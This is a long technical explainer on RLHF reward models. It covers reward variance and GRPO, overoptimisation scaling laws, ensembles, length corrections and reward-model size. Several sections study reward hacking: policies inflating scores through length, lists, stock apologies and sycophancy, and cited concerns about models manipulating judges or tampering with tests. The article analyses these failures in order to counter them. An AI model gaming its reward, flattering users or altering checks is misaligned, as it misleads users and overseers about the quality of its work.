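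The correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward also differed between models. After one epoch, it was 0.83 for Pythia-2.8B, but only 0.41 for Pythia-1B and 0.26 for a version of Pythia-1B fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. Each correlation comes from at most seven reward models. Variance correlated more strongly with how fast the reward model's own score rose (0.98, 0.94 and 0.66). The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the true gain than variance alone did in all three cases (0.94, 0.89 and 0.29).

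### Different policies, different reward models

In the second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues trained six policies with four published reward models. The table shows the gain in true reward, with the best result for each policy in bold.

| Policy | GRM-Llama 3B | GRM-Gemma 2B | Tulu 2 8B | RM-Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned by the team | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
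| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia 2.8B | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned by the team | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |
| *RewardBench score* | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |

The best reward model varies among the three smaller policies. GRM-Llama, which also has the highest RewardBench score, is best for every larger policy, although the differences for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct are within the margin of error. The third theorem proves that the best reward model can depend on the policy, but it is unclear from these results how often it does.

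RM-Gemma shows the danger of high variance without accuracy. It had the highest variance for all six policies, and the score it assigned rose the most every time. For the fine-tuned Llama 3B, that score rose by 0.87, while the true reward rose by only 0.24, the smallest gain of the four.

A reward model with higher variance does not always train a better policy. On Pythia 1B's answers, the two GRM models were equally accurate, at 70.0%, and GRM-Llama had the higher variance (0.53 against 0.41), but GRM-Gemma trained the better policy. The gap grew when the team repeated the run with GRPO, where GRM-Gemma's policy gained 0.131 and GRM-Llama's gained 0.067.

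The same reward model can also separate one policy's answers much better than another's. GRM-Llama's variance was 0.56 on the fine-tuned Llama 1B and 0.32 on Meta's Instruct version of the same model. Heavily trained policies may write more similar answers, which would leave fewer differences for any reward model to score.

### Assumptions behind the proofs

All three theorems assume that training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, but real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. This probably makes low variance more harmful than the theory implies, because random error can hide a weak gradient.

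The second and third theorems also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer and so learns nothing about similar answers when it is trained on one. A real language model shares its parameters across all answers, so what it learns about politeness in one reply carries over to others. The first theorem doesn't assume a tabular policy and applies to ordinary language models.

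However, the first theorem cannot predict how long a training run will take. The constant C is divided by the square of the maximum answer length, so for answers of 512 tokens the minimum time it gives is tiny. C also shrinks if the policy becomes more sensitive to its parameters during training, which could in principle make up for low variance. Razin and colleagues argue that this does not happen in practice, since variance still correlated with progress in their experiments.

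### Does rescaling the scores solve the problem?

Larger scores hardly changed the results in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, even though multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. When the variance is low, the estimated gradient may be mostly noise, and multiplying the scores enlarges the noise too. Adam, the usual optimiser, also adjusts for the overall size of the gradient in a batch. It does not adjust for each prompt separately, as Razin and colleagues pointed out in 2023, so prompts with low variance still contribute little compared with the others.

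In another test, the 2025 team rescaled the reward models to have the same average variance, so the theorem gives them all the same minimum time. But training still raised a reward model's own score faster if the model had high variance before rescaling, with a correlation of 0.94, so average variance can't be the full explanation.

GRPO also divides the scores by the spread within each group of answers. In the three-answer example, Model A's scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and Model B's become −1.41, 0.82 and 0.59, so Model A is no longer slow. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying a group's scores by any positive number changes nothing, and every group with any spread carries the same total weight. If seven answers in a group of eight have the same score and the eighth is slightly higher, the eighth gets 2.47 and the others get −0.35,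 whether the difference is 1 or 0.001.

The case against accurate reward models with low variance is weaker, at least under GRPO. The first theorem describes the gradient of the ordinary RLHF objective, and GRPO changes that gradient by dividing by the group's spread. Razin and colleagues tested their shrunken ArmoRM only with RLOO, which does not do this division, whereas GRPO would have undone most of the shrinkage.

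The drawback is that GRPO enlarges errors as much as real differences. Suppose a reward model's scores contain random errors with a variance of 0.01, and the real differences have a variance of 1 on one prompt and 0.01 on another. GRPO gives both prompts equal weight, even though errors make up about 1% of the total variance on the first and half on the second.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a Bradley-Terry reward model, with and without the division. Removing the division raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat test judged by a language model, from 48.7% to 52.6%. The score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a similar test, rose from 61.1 to 68.1, though the margins of error overlap slightly. The division made little difference in mathematics, where the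 rewards were exact right-or-wrong scores. Dividing seems to do the most harm when the scores come from a learned reward model.

The same problem appears in image generation, where similar pictures often get nearly identical scores. GRPO turns these tiny gaps into large rewards. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this "illusory advantage" and replaces the scores with each picture's win rate in pairwise comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) keeps the scores but has the reward model estimate how uncertain each one is.

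*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) points out that the division also makes training steadier, because it keeps updates at a similar size from prompt to prompt. Other methods treat the spread differently. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, while DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update. A compromise is to divide by the spread of the whole batch, which removes the reward model's arbitrary scale but still gives more weight to prompts whose answers the model separates clearly.

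### Ways to raise the variance

One practical method, already used in the first set of experiments, is to train the reward model on pairs of the policy's own answers. Using only such pairs instead of none doubled the variance, from 0.31 to 0.63, and raised accuracy on the policy's answers by 7 points. It also lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers by 13 points, so the change could look like a mistake on a benchmark built from other models' answers. Razin and colleagues also suggest training reward models to leave a larger margin between chosen and rejected answers, and combining several reward models so that one can separate answers that another scores alike.

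Developers can instead adjust the scores during training. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) spreads out the scores in each group as far as possible without changing their average, reversing their order or going outside a fixed range. If four equally likely answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The variance rises from 0.05 to 0.25, but the difference between the best two answers disappears. In tests with a Pythia policy and the two GRM reward models, the true reward rose faster than with ordinary GRPO. Since GRPO divides by the group's spread afterwards, the larger variance cannot have caused the improvement. The new spacing of the scores probably did, perhaps because it removes small, unreliable differences.

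Another approach is to choose prompts with high reward variance. *MMR1* (2025), which trains models to reason about images and text, proves that for a simple policy-gradient method, the expected progress on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. This complements the theorem above, which shows that low variance guarantees slow progress. High variance guarantees some progress only in the reward used for training.

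*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) measured the effect in language models trained to act over several steps. The paper sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance. The task's contribution to the gradient grew steadily from the lowest group to the highest, while the contribution from the KL penalty and a term that encourages varied output stayed the same. These two terms therefore dominated the update on low-variance prompts, and the policy drifted towards stock reasoning that ignored the prompt. The paper's method keeps only the highest-variance prompts that together account for a chosen share of the total variance. If four prompts have variances of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and the share is 80%, only the first two remain. This improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code. The method is riskier with a learned reward model, because a prompt can also have high variance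 when the reward model scores its answers erratically.

A more detailed reward can help too. When a judge awards points for each item in a list of criteria, many answers get the same total. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) replaces the total with a statistical estimate of quality. Across 12 combinations of dataset and policy, the share of reward variation that lay between answers to the same prompt was 1.2 to 2.2 times as large as with point totals, and fewer answers tied.

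### High variance in the wrong place

Artificially creating variance in rewards does not always help. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers groups in which every answer is correct, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Adding made-up answers with a reward of 0 creates a difference. With eight correct answers, one added failure gives each correct answer a standardised reward of 0.33, and eight added failures raise this to 0.97. More failures would raise it further, but the larger standardised rewards did not improve performance.

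Variance can also come from the wrong answers. In later work, Shang and colleagues studied a policy that is much more likely to write a mediocre answer than the best one. Suppose it writes the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 10% of the time and bad ones 89% of the time, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The reward variance is about 0.32. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, the variance drops to 0.04, but the policy reaches the best answer much sooner. This is because under the true rewards, it first learns to write the mediocre answer almost every time and gets stuck there.

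Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for following either could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both, though in some cases the partial reward worked better.

Finally, some prompts should have low reward variance. When several answers are equally good, as in RewardBench 2's Ties domain, spreading out their scores would speed up training only by teaching the policy a preference that people don't have.

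## What goes wrong when a policy is trained hard against a reward model?

Training a policy against a reward model usually improves its answers at first, but training for too long leads to overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what people wanted. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

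### Why training finds a reward model's errors

A reward model can cause problems even if it overrates only a few answers, because optimisation selects for high scores. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers contain a stock phrase that the reward model rates far too highly. In a benchmark of random pairs of these answers, only about 2% of the pairs would include the phrase, so the errors would barely lower accuracy. But best-of-N sampling picks an answer with the phrase whenever there is one. This happens for 4% of prompts when N is 4, 63% when N is 100 and nearly all prompts when N is 1,000.

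Reinforcement learning has the same effect on the policy's probabilities. If the phrase adds 3 points and the answers are otherwise equally good, the best policy under the RLHF objective uses it in 17% of answers when the penalty strength is 1, in 80% when it is 0.5, and in practically all when it is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives a general formula for the true reward lost this way. The formula contains an exponent equal to the reward model's error divided by the penalty strength, so weakening the penalty magnifies errors very quickly.

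Training can also lead the policy to write answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to give longer answers higher scores may keep doing so for answers longer than any in that data.

### The founding experiment

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model instead. This gold evaluator was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It scored pairs of answers from the policy, and the answer with the higher score always counted as preferred. The team labelled 100,000 pairs this way and kept 10% for testing.

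They used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-N sampling or PPO, and checked the results with the gold evaluator. The main policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and most PPO runs had no KL penalty.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model chose as it was given more answers to choose from.

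| Answers sampled | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy had selected the right answer after 10 samples, but then replaced it with worse ones. The gold evaluator also makes mistakes, since it scores the pothole above the sponge. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold evaluator, but not how far the gold evaluator departs from people's judgments.

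### Two curves and their peaks

Single questions give erratic results, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-N sampling, they calculated the divergence directly from N as log N − (N − 1)/N, using natural logarithms. These formulas fitted the results:

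best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations. The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curve to the data and differ between the two methods. (This β is not the strength of the KL penalty.) Roughly, α describes how fast the answers improve at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce the score. The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

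Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N:

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α / 2β and the peak gain is α² / 4β

For reinforcement learning:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1) and the peak gain is βd

The α and β values here are invented for illustration. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.00. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.24, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = 4.5 with a gain of 1.08.

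| d | KL divergence | N needed | Gain, best-of-N | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.7 billion | 0.36 | 1.08 |
| 8 | 64 | out of reach | | 0.81 |
| 12.2 | 149 | out of reach | | 0.00 |

With these coefficients, the compute needed for best-of-N sampling becomes impractical before the method can do much damage. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and a long enough run would lose all its gains.

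In the real experiments, reinforcement learning also took a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to improve the answers and to make them worse, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### Proxy size, data and policy size

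For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, β also fell, but α hardly changed. Even a small drop in β has a large effect because β appears in an exponent. In the example above, lowering β by 10% moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 35 and raises it by 19%.

More preference data also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but the coefficients did not follow such a clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave a substantially higher one.

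The team compared two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The larger policy was therefore no better at exploiting the proxy, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

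### Noise and unfamiliar answers

If the proxy's only error were random noise, as in the simple model by Wen and colleagues, part of every gain in its score would be false, but the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues think such noise mainly lowers α. They attribute the fall, and therefore β, mostly to answers outside the proxy's training data, where its scores become unreliable.

They also describe a more worrying possibility, in which the policy deliberately manipulates the reward model. They thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) now lists manipulation of judges among the known forms of reward hacking, along with tampering with the tests meant to check a model's work.

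### What later work confirmed and changed

Other groups have found the same rise and fall in open models, and it doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar curve for methods such as DPO. The fall is not always steep, as Wen and colleagues found with one of their gold evaluators.

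The missing rule for data came in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator from NVIDIA and small Qwen3 proxies. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers to Chatbot Arena prompts, then sampled up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They also proved an upper limit for a simplified setting in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution:

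gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to the prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further from its starting point can't raise the limit, because the data contain too little information about which answers are best.

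More data therefore brings diminishing returns. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 38%. The KL divergence worth using also grows slowly, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in data. Since nobody knows p for a real dataset, the rule gives the rate at which a KL budget should grow with the data, but not its size.

The measured peaks closely fitted the predicted square root of log M, which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the experiment mainly rules out faster growth. The pattern also held, with a slightly looser fit, when noise made a third of the labels differ from the gold evaluator's ranking. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning, without training a policy.

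Monteiro Paes and colleagues confirmed that reinforcement learning uses KL divergence inefficiently. They calculated the highest reward any method could reach at each level of divergence on a summarisation task and a safety task. Best-of-N came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. But the researchers scored the policies with the same reward model that guided them, so a method near the limit is good at raising that model's score, which is useful only as long as the score is accurate.

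### What overoptimisation looks like

The most common problem is that answers get longer. In the Google study *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained a policy to summarize Reddit posts better, using reward models built on the open T5 language models. The summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts, although raters in the human preference data only slightly favored either trait. NVIDIA likewise found that training with its 7B reward model raised scores by making answers longer.

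Policies may also adopt a fixed format. In the Google team's experiments with a chat assistant, the share of answers containing a list rose from about 8% to 50%. Preferred and rejected answers in the training data had contained lists equally often, so counting lists in the data would not have predicted this change. Repeating a phrase can also raise a policy's score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

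How the policy drifts depends on the reward. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries for agreeing with the source text, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Policies can also learn to agree with whatever the user believes, which researchers call sycophancy. Wang, Tian and colleagues attribute such habits to compression. A single score represents truthfulness, tone, safety and much else, so very different answers can earn the same score, and the policy gradually learns to favour whichever is easiest to produce.

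### Better chat, worse instruction-following

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade shows that a policy can get worse at one thing while improving at almost everything else. The table compares its 8B thinking model before and after RLHF. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions, such as a word limit, while ArenaHard uses a language model to judge chat answers.

| Test | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change |
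|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (chat) | 71.7 | 89.9 | +18.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 75.1 | +3.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 | 67.3 | +10.6 |
| IFEval (strict instructions) | 66.3 | 45.5 | −20.8 |

A version of the model that can also answer without thinking lost almost as much, 20.7 points. Wang, Lee and colleagues give two reasons. The RLHF prompts resembled those in IFEval, so training changed how the model handled that kind of request, and the reward model gave high scores to qualities that people like even when they conflicted with the exact instruction. For example, if the user asked for at most 300 words, a 320-word answer breaks the instruction even though it might otherwise be better than a 290-word one.

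Most of the model's abilities were still improving, so this differs from the usual rise and fall. The reward model gave too little weight to one requirement, and training raised the score by sacrificing that requirement. A developer who tested only chat, mathematics and programming would have missed the problem.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty is the standard remedy and is easy to apply. But it penalizes good and bad changes alike, so it also limits real improvements.

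Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, but policies trained with and without it had about the same gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Later experiments show that a penalty can reduce overoptimisation but also limit how good the policy becomes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, needed a penalty strength of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation with a single reward model, and the resulting policy was considerably worse than it could have been. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) similarly criticises penalties applied to each token, which reduce reward hacking but restrict what the policy can learn. A weak penalty may not be enough. One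 NVIDIA run with a penalty strength of 0.001 and a 7B reward model was stable for only about 350 steps. With its 72B reward model, NVIDIA used no penalty, and training was stable.

Early stopping avoids the need to choose a penalty strength, but the developer has to know when to stop. The reward model's own score doesn't show this, because it is still rising at that point. Testing the policy with another reward model is better, but the two may share errors if they were trained on the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same data and with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on those data. The PaLM 2 evaluation revealed more reward hacking. The 2025 paper on information-theoretic reward modelling offers a tool that monitors training for signs of reward hacking and can show when to stop.

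### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five from the same backbone and data, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the examples. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

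Suppose the five models give one answer scores of 3.0, 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8, and all give another answer 1.3. The first answer has the higher average (1.4), probably because one model overrates it. But its lowest score is 0.8, and its average minus half the variance is 1.07, so the second answer ranks higher under both cautious methods.

The experiment followed the design by Gao and colleagues, using open models. The policy was a 1.4B Pythia model, the main proxies had 44 million parameters, and a 7B reward model served as the gold evaluator. Because human annotators often disagree, the team also ran a version with 25% of the preference labels wrong. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. The cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, but the plain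 average did when labels were noisy.

In PPO, the cautious ensemble methods reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 to these methods prevented it with no noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, so the ensemble let the policy move much further from its starting point.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They pretrained five T5 models that differed only in their random seeds, then made five reward models from each. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But two reward models with different pretraining disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time, and training a policy increased their disagreement. Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more, even about answers that the others rated poorly.

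An ensemble is therefore more useful if its members have different pretraining. In best-of-N summarisation, such an ensemble beat the starting policy 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. The lists, long summaries and missing numbers described above still appeared with these more varied ensembles, because all the members had learned to reward the same habits. Their scores did not disagree, so the ensemble could not detect the problem.

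Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved why this happens. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average score approaches the one that the members' typical scores would produce. If the members' errors cancel out, this is the policy people want, and the gap between it and the trained policy shrinks with the square root of the number of members. If the members share a bias, adding more of them brings the trained policy closer to one with that same bias.

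The main drawback is the extra computation, because every member of the ensemble must score every answer. Fine-tuning five copies of a small open model is practical, but pretraining five models is not. Developers could instead combine reward models built on public backbones from different families, though many of these were trained on the same preference datasets and may share the resulting errors. Taking the lowest score also makes sense only if the models' scores have a common zero. Eisenstein and colleagues did this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulled the scores of each pair towards zero.

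### Retraining on the policy's own answers

Another remedy is to update the reward model during training. People or a strong judge compare some of the policy's latest answers, and the developer retrains the reward model on these comparisons before continuing. If the policy has started writing lists for everything, the new data will include poor answers with lists, and the reward model can learn to rate them lower.

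Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds of training each cover an equal part of the total distance d, the final gain is:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With the invented coefficients from the earlier example, four rounds ending at d = 4.5 would give a gain of 2.6 instead of 1.1. This is probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail once the rounds become very short, and Gao and colleagues did not test it by running several rounds. The formula also leaves α unchanged, so retraining would not remove the part of the error due to ordinary noise.

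In experiments by Razin and colleagues, on-policy data also made reward models more accurate on the policy's answers. But retraining is expensive because each round needs new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a cheaper update that uses the policy's hidden states, which differ considerably between overoptimised and normal answers. Retraining can also fail to correct errors that the judge shares with the policy. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that policies and their evaluators may end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them.

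### Correcting for length

Because length is such a common shortcut, many developers correct for it directly. The simplest correction subtracts a small amount from a response's score for each token it contains. Another approach gives the reward model two heads, one to capture the effect of length and one to score the remaining differences in quality, and uses only the second to train the policy.

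NVIDIA tested a change to the policy's loss function in experiments with its 7B reward model. A token-level loss averages over all the tokens in a batch, so long answers count for more, while a sequence-level loss averages within each answer first, so every answer counts equally. NVIDIA then limited extreme rewards by standardising the scores within each group and squeezing them into the range from −1 to 1. All three runs had the same weak KL penalty.

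| Method | Best step before collapse | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level loss | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Sequence-level loss and limited rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

The sequence-level loss reduced the growth in length and improved both scores. Limiting the rewards kept training stable for longer, but the adjusted score fell slightly, so the last gain in the ordinary score may come from style. The same techniques did not help with the 72B reward model. Wang, Lee and colleagues recommend using them only when training shows signs of instability.

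Length corrections need few resources but address only one shortcut. They can also harm answers that need to be long, and would worsen results where the policy already writes too little, as in the summaries rewarded for factual agreement. NVIDIA's later method, used for Nemotron 3 Nano, compares lengths only among answers to the same prompt, which reduces the harm to answers that need to be long.

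### Keeping to familiar prompts

A reward model is less reliable on prompts unlike those in its training data. When Wang, Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-Cascade, they found that such prompts often made RLHF unstable and sometimes caused it to collapse. They therefore took all their RLHF prompts from the preference data used to train the reward model.

They also removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming, because programs could check those answers more reliably in later stages. In an early experiment, keeping the mathematics prompts lowered the AIME 2025 result by 2%. Scores on mathematics and programming rose during RLHF even without these prompts, as the earlier table shows.

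Restricting RLHF to the reward model's training prompts needs no extra computation, but it requires access to those prompts. Anyone who downloads a reward model whose training data is private can only guess what they are. The restriction also prevents RLHF from covering new kinds of request until someone collects preferences for them. Even on the training prompts, the policy's answers keep changing and may become unlike those the reward model was trained on. The loss on IFEval happened despite this restriction.

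### Combining the score with a program's check

NVIDIA added another stage of reinforcement learning to repair the damage to instruction-following, using prompts whose instructions a program could check. The program's check alone was not a good enough reward, because a badly written summary could earn full marks by staying under 300 words. Early experiments with this reward made the model's chat answers worse.

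For its thinking models, the team combined the program's check with the 72B reward model's score:

reward = 1 + sigmoid(z) if the answer follows the instructions

reward = 0 if it does not

Here z is the reward model's score, standardised within the group of answers as in GRPO. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns it into a number between 0 and 1. An answer that follows the instructions therefore gets a reward above 1, and one that breaks them gets 0, however well written it is. The next table gives an example with four answers.

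| Answer | z | Follows the instructions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.34 | No | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | Yes | 1.61 |
| C | −0.45 | Yes | 1.39 |
| D | −1.34 | Yes | 1.21 |

Answer A has the highest score from the reward model but breaks the instructions, so training makes it less likely. The other three answers have rewards above the average of 1.05, so GRPO makes them more likely, including D, the worst written. Quality has more influence when every answer follows the instructions, because their rewards then differ only by the reward model's score.

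This stage raised the 8B thinking model's IFEval score from 45.5 to 83.3, well above its level before RLHF. Its ArenaHard score fell from 89.9 to 86.3. Its AIME 2025 score also fell, from 75.1 to 72.3, though later training on mathematics more than made up for that drop. Wang, Lee and colleagues do not report scores for training with the program's check alone, so it is unclear how much of the chat ability the reward model preserved.

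The model that can answer with or without thinking did not need the combined reward. The team used the program's check as its reward and trained it this way only in non-thinking mode, which raised IFEval from 50.1 to 90.4 and lowered ArenaHard by 2.1 points. They suspect that a model already trained with RLHF is less likely to write poor answers in this mode just to pass the check. Both methods require instructions that a program can check, so neither would help with an assistant that flatters its users or apologises too often.

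## Can a small reward model guide a larger policy?

A small reward model can guide a larger policy, at least some of the time. Reward models with 4 to 32 billion parameters have improved policies two to six times their size. But when researchers hold the training data constant, a larger reward model usually produces a better policy. Few experiments have used a reward model much smaller than the policy.

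"Small" can mean that the reward model has fewer parameters than the policy or that it is less capable. The two often go together, but not always.

### Memory and cost per score

In the usual 16-bit format, each parameter takes 2 bytes. A 72B reward model occupies 144 GB, more than an 80 GB graphics processor can hold, while a 1.7B model occupies 3.4 GB and can share a processor with other work. Memory is scarce during RLHF because PPO may need four models at once: the policy, the reward model, the value function and a frozen copy of the starting policy.

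A small reward model also needs less computation per score. Reading a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a 72B model needs about 42 times as much computation as a 1.7B model to read the same answer. NVIDIA's RLHF stage for Nemotron-Cascade scored 1,024 answers per step for about 800 steps, or roughly 820,000 answers. The saving for the whole run is much less than 42-fold, since the policy still has to write every answer one token at a time. With best-of-N sampling, the reward model keeps scoring answers after training.

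### Judging may be easier than writing

The argument for small reward models is that recognising a good answer takes less ability than producing one. Someone who couldn't plan a rail journey across five countries can still check that each train leaves after the previous one arrives. A reward model can also make some mistakes without ruining the policy, because training uses many thousands of scores and purely random errors partly cancel out.

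The argument against using a small reward model to guide a larger policy concerns errors that are not random. A reward model can detect that a fluent reply gives the wrong dose of a medicine only if it knows the right dose. A larger policy probably knows more and writes more persuasively, so it may make errors that a small reward model cannot detect. If replies containing those errors score well, training makes the errors more common.

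Even a judge with enough knowledge can miss a mistake. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, 2026) describes a 1.5B policy that was working out how many pictures three children had drawn. Every step was correct until the last, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A 7B Qwen2.5 judge accepted the answer with a score of 0.82 out of 1. The judge was almost five times the size of the policy, but it had to answer yes or no without first working through the sum.

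### NVIDIA's runs with 7B to 72B reward models

While developing Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used each one in the same RLHF recipe to train the same policy, an earlier 7B reasoning model from NVIDIA.

The largest reward model produced the best policy on the chat test ArenaHard when scores were adjusted for length and formatting, which is called style control. The policy trained with the 7B reward model scored much higher without style control than with it, because it was raising its reward by writing longer answers. With the 72B reward model, answer length stayed much more stable.

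The effect on other skills was smaller. The policy trained with the 72B reward model was about 3% more accurate on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, than the one trained with the 7B model. On programming tests, Wang and colleagues reported differences within 1%, although in one figure caption they describe a noticeable loss of coding ability with smaller reward models.

None of these reward models was smaller than the policy. The 7B one was the same size, and training with it still needed extra safeguards to stay stable, so matching the policy's size is not enough to make a reward model reliable. The trend suggests that a 1B or 2B reward model would have done worse, but NVIDIA did not test one. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, NVIDIA used a much larger 235B judge to train a 30B policy.

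### Judges from 0.6B to 14B

Raychev and colleagues tested smaller judges. Their October 2026 study covers creative writing and uses Qwen3 models throughout. It had four steps:

1. The team trained a 32B gold evaluator on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. On 1,000 other pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time.
2. The gold evaluator labelled about 21,800 pairs of stories, which the team used to train judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. There were two versions of each. Answer-only judges learned by supervised fine-tuning to name the better story at once. Reasoning judges learned by GRPO to think before answering.
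3. The judges trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters through online DPO.
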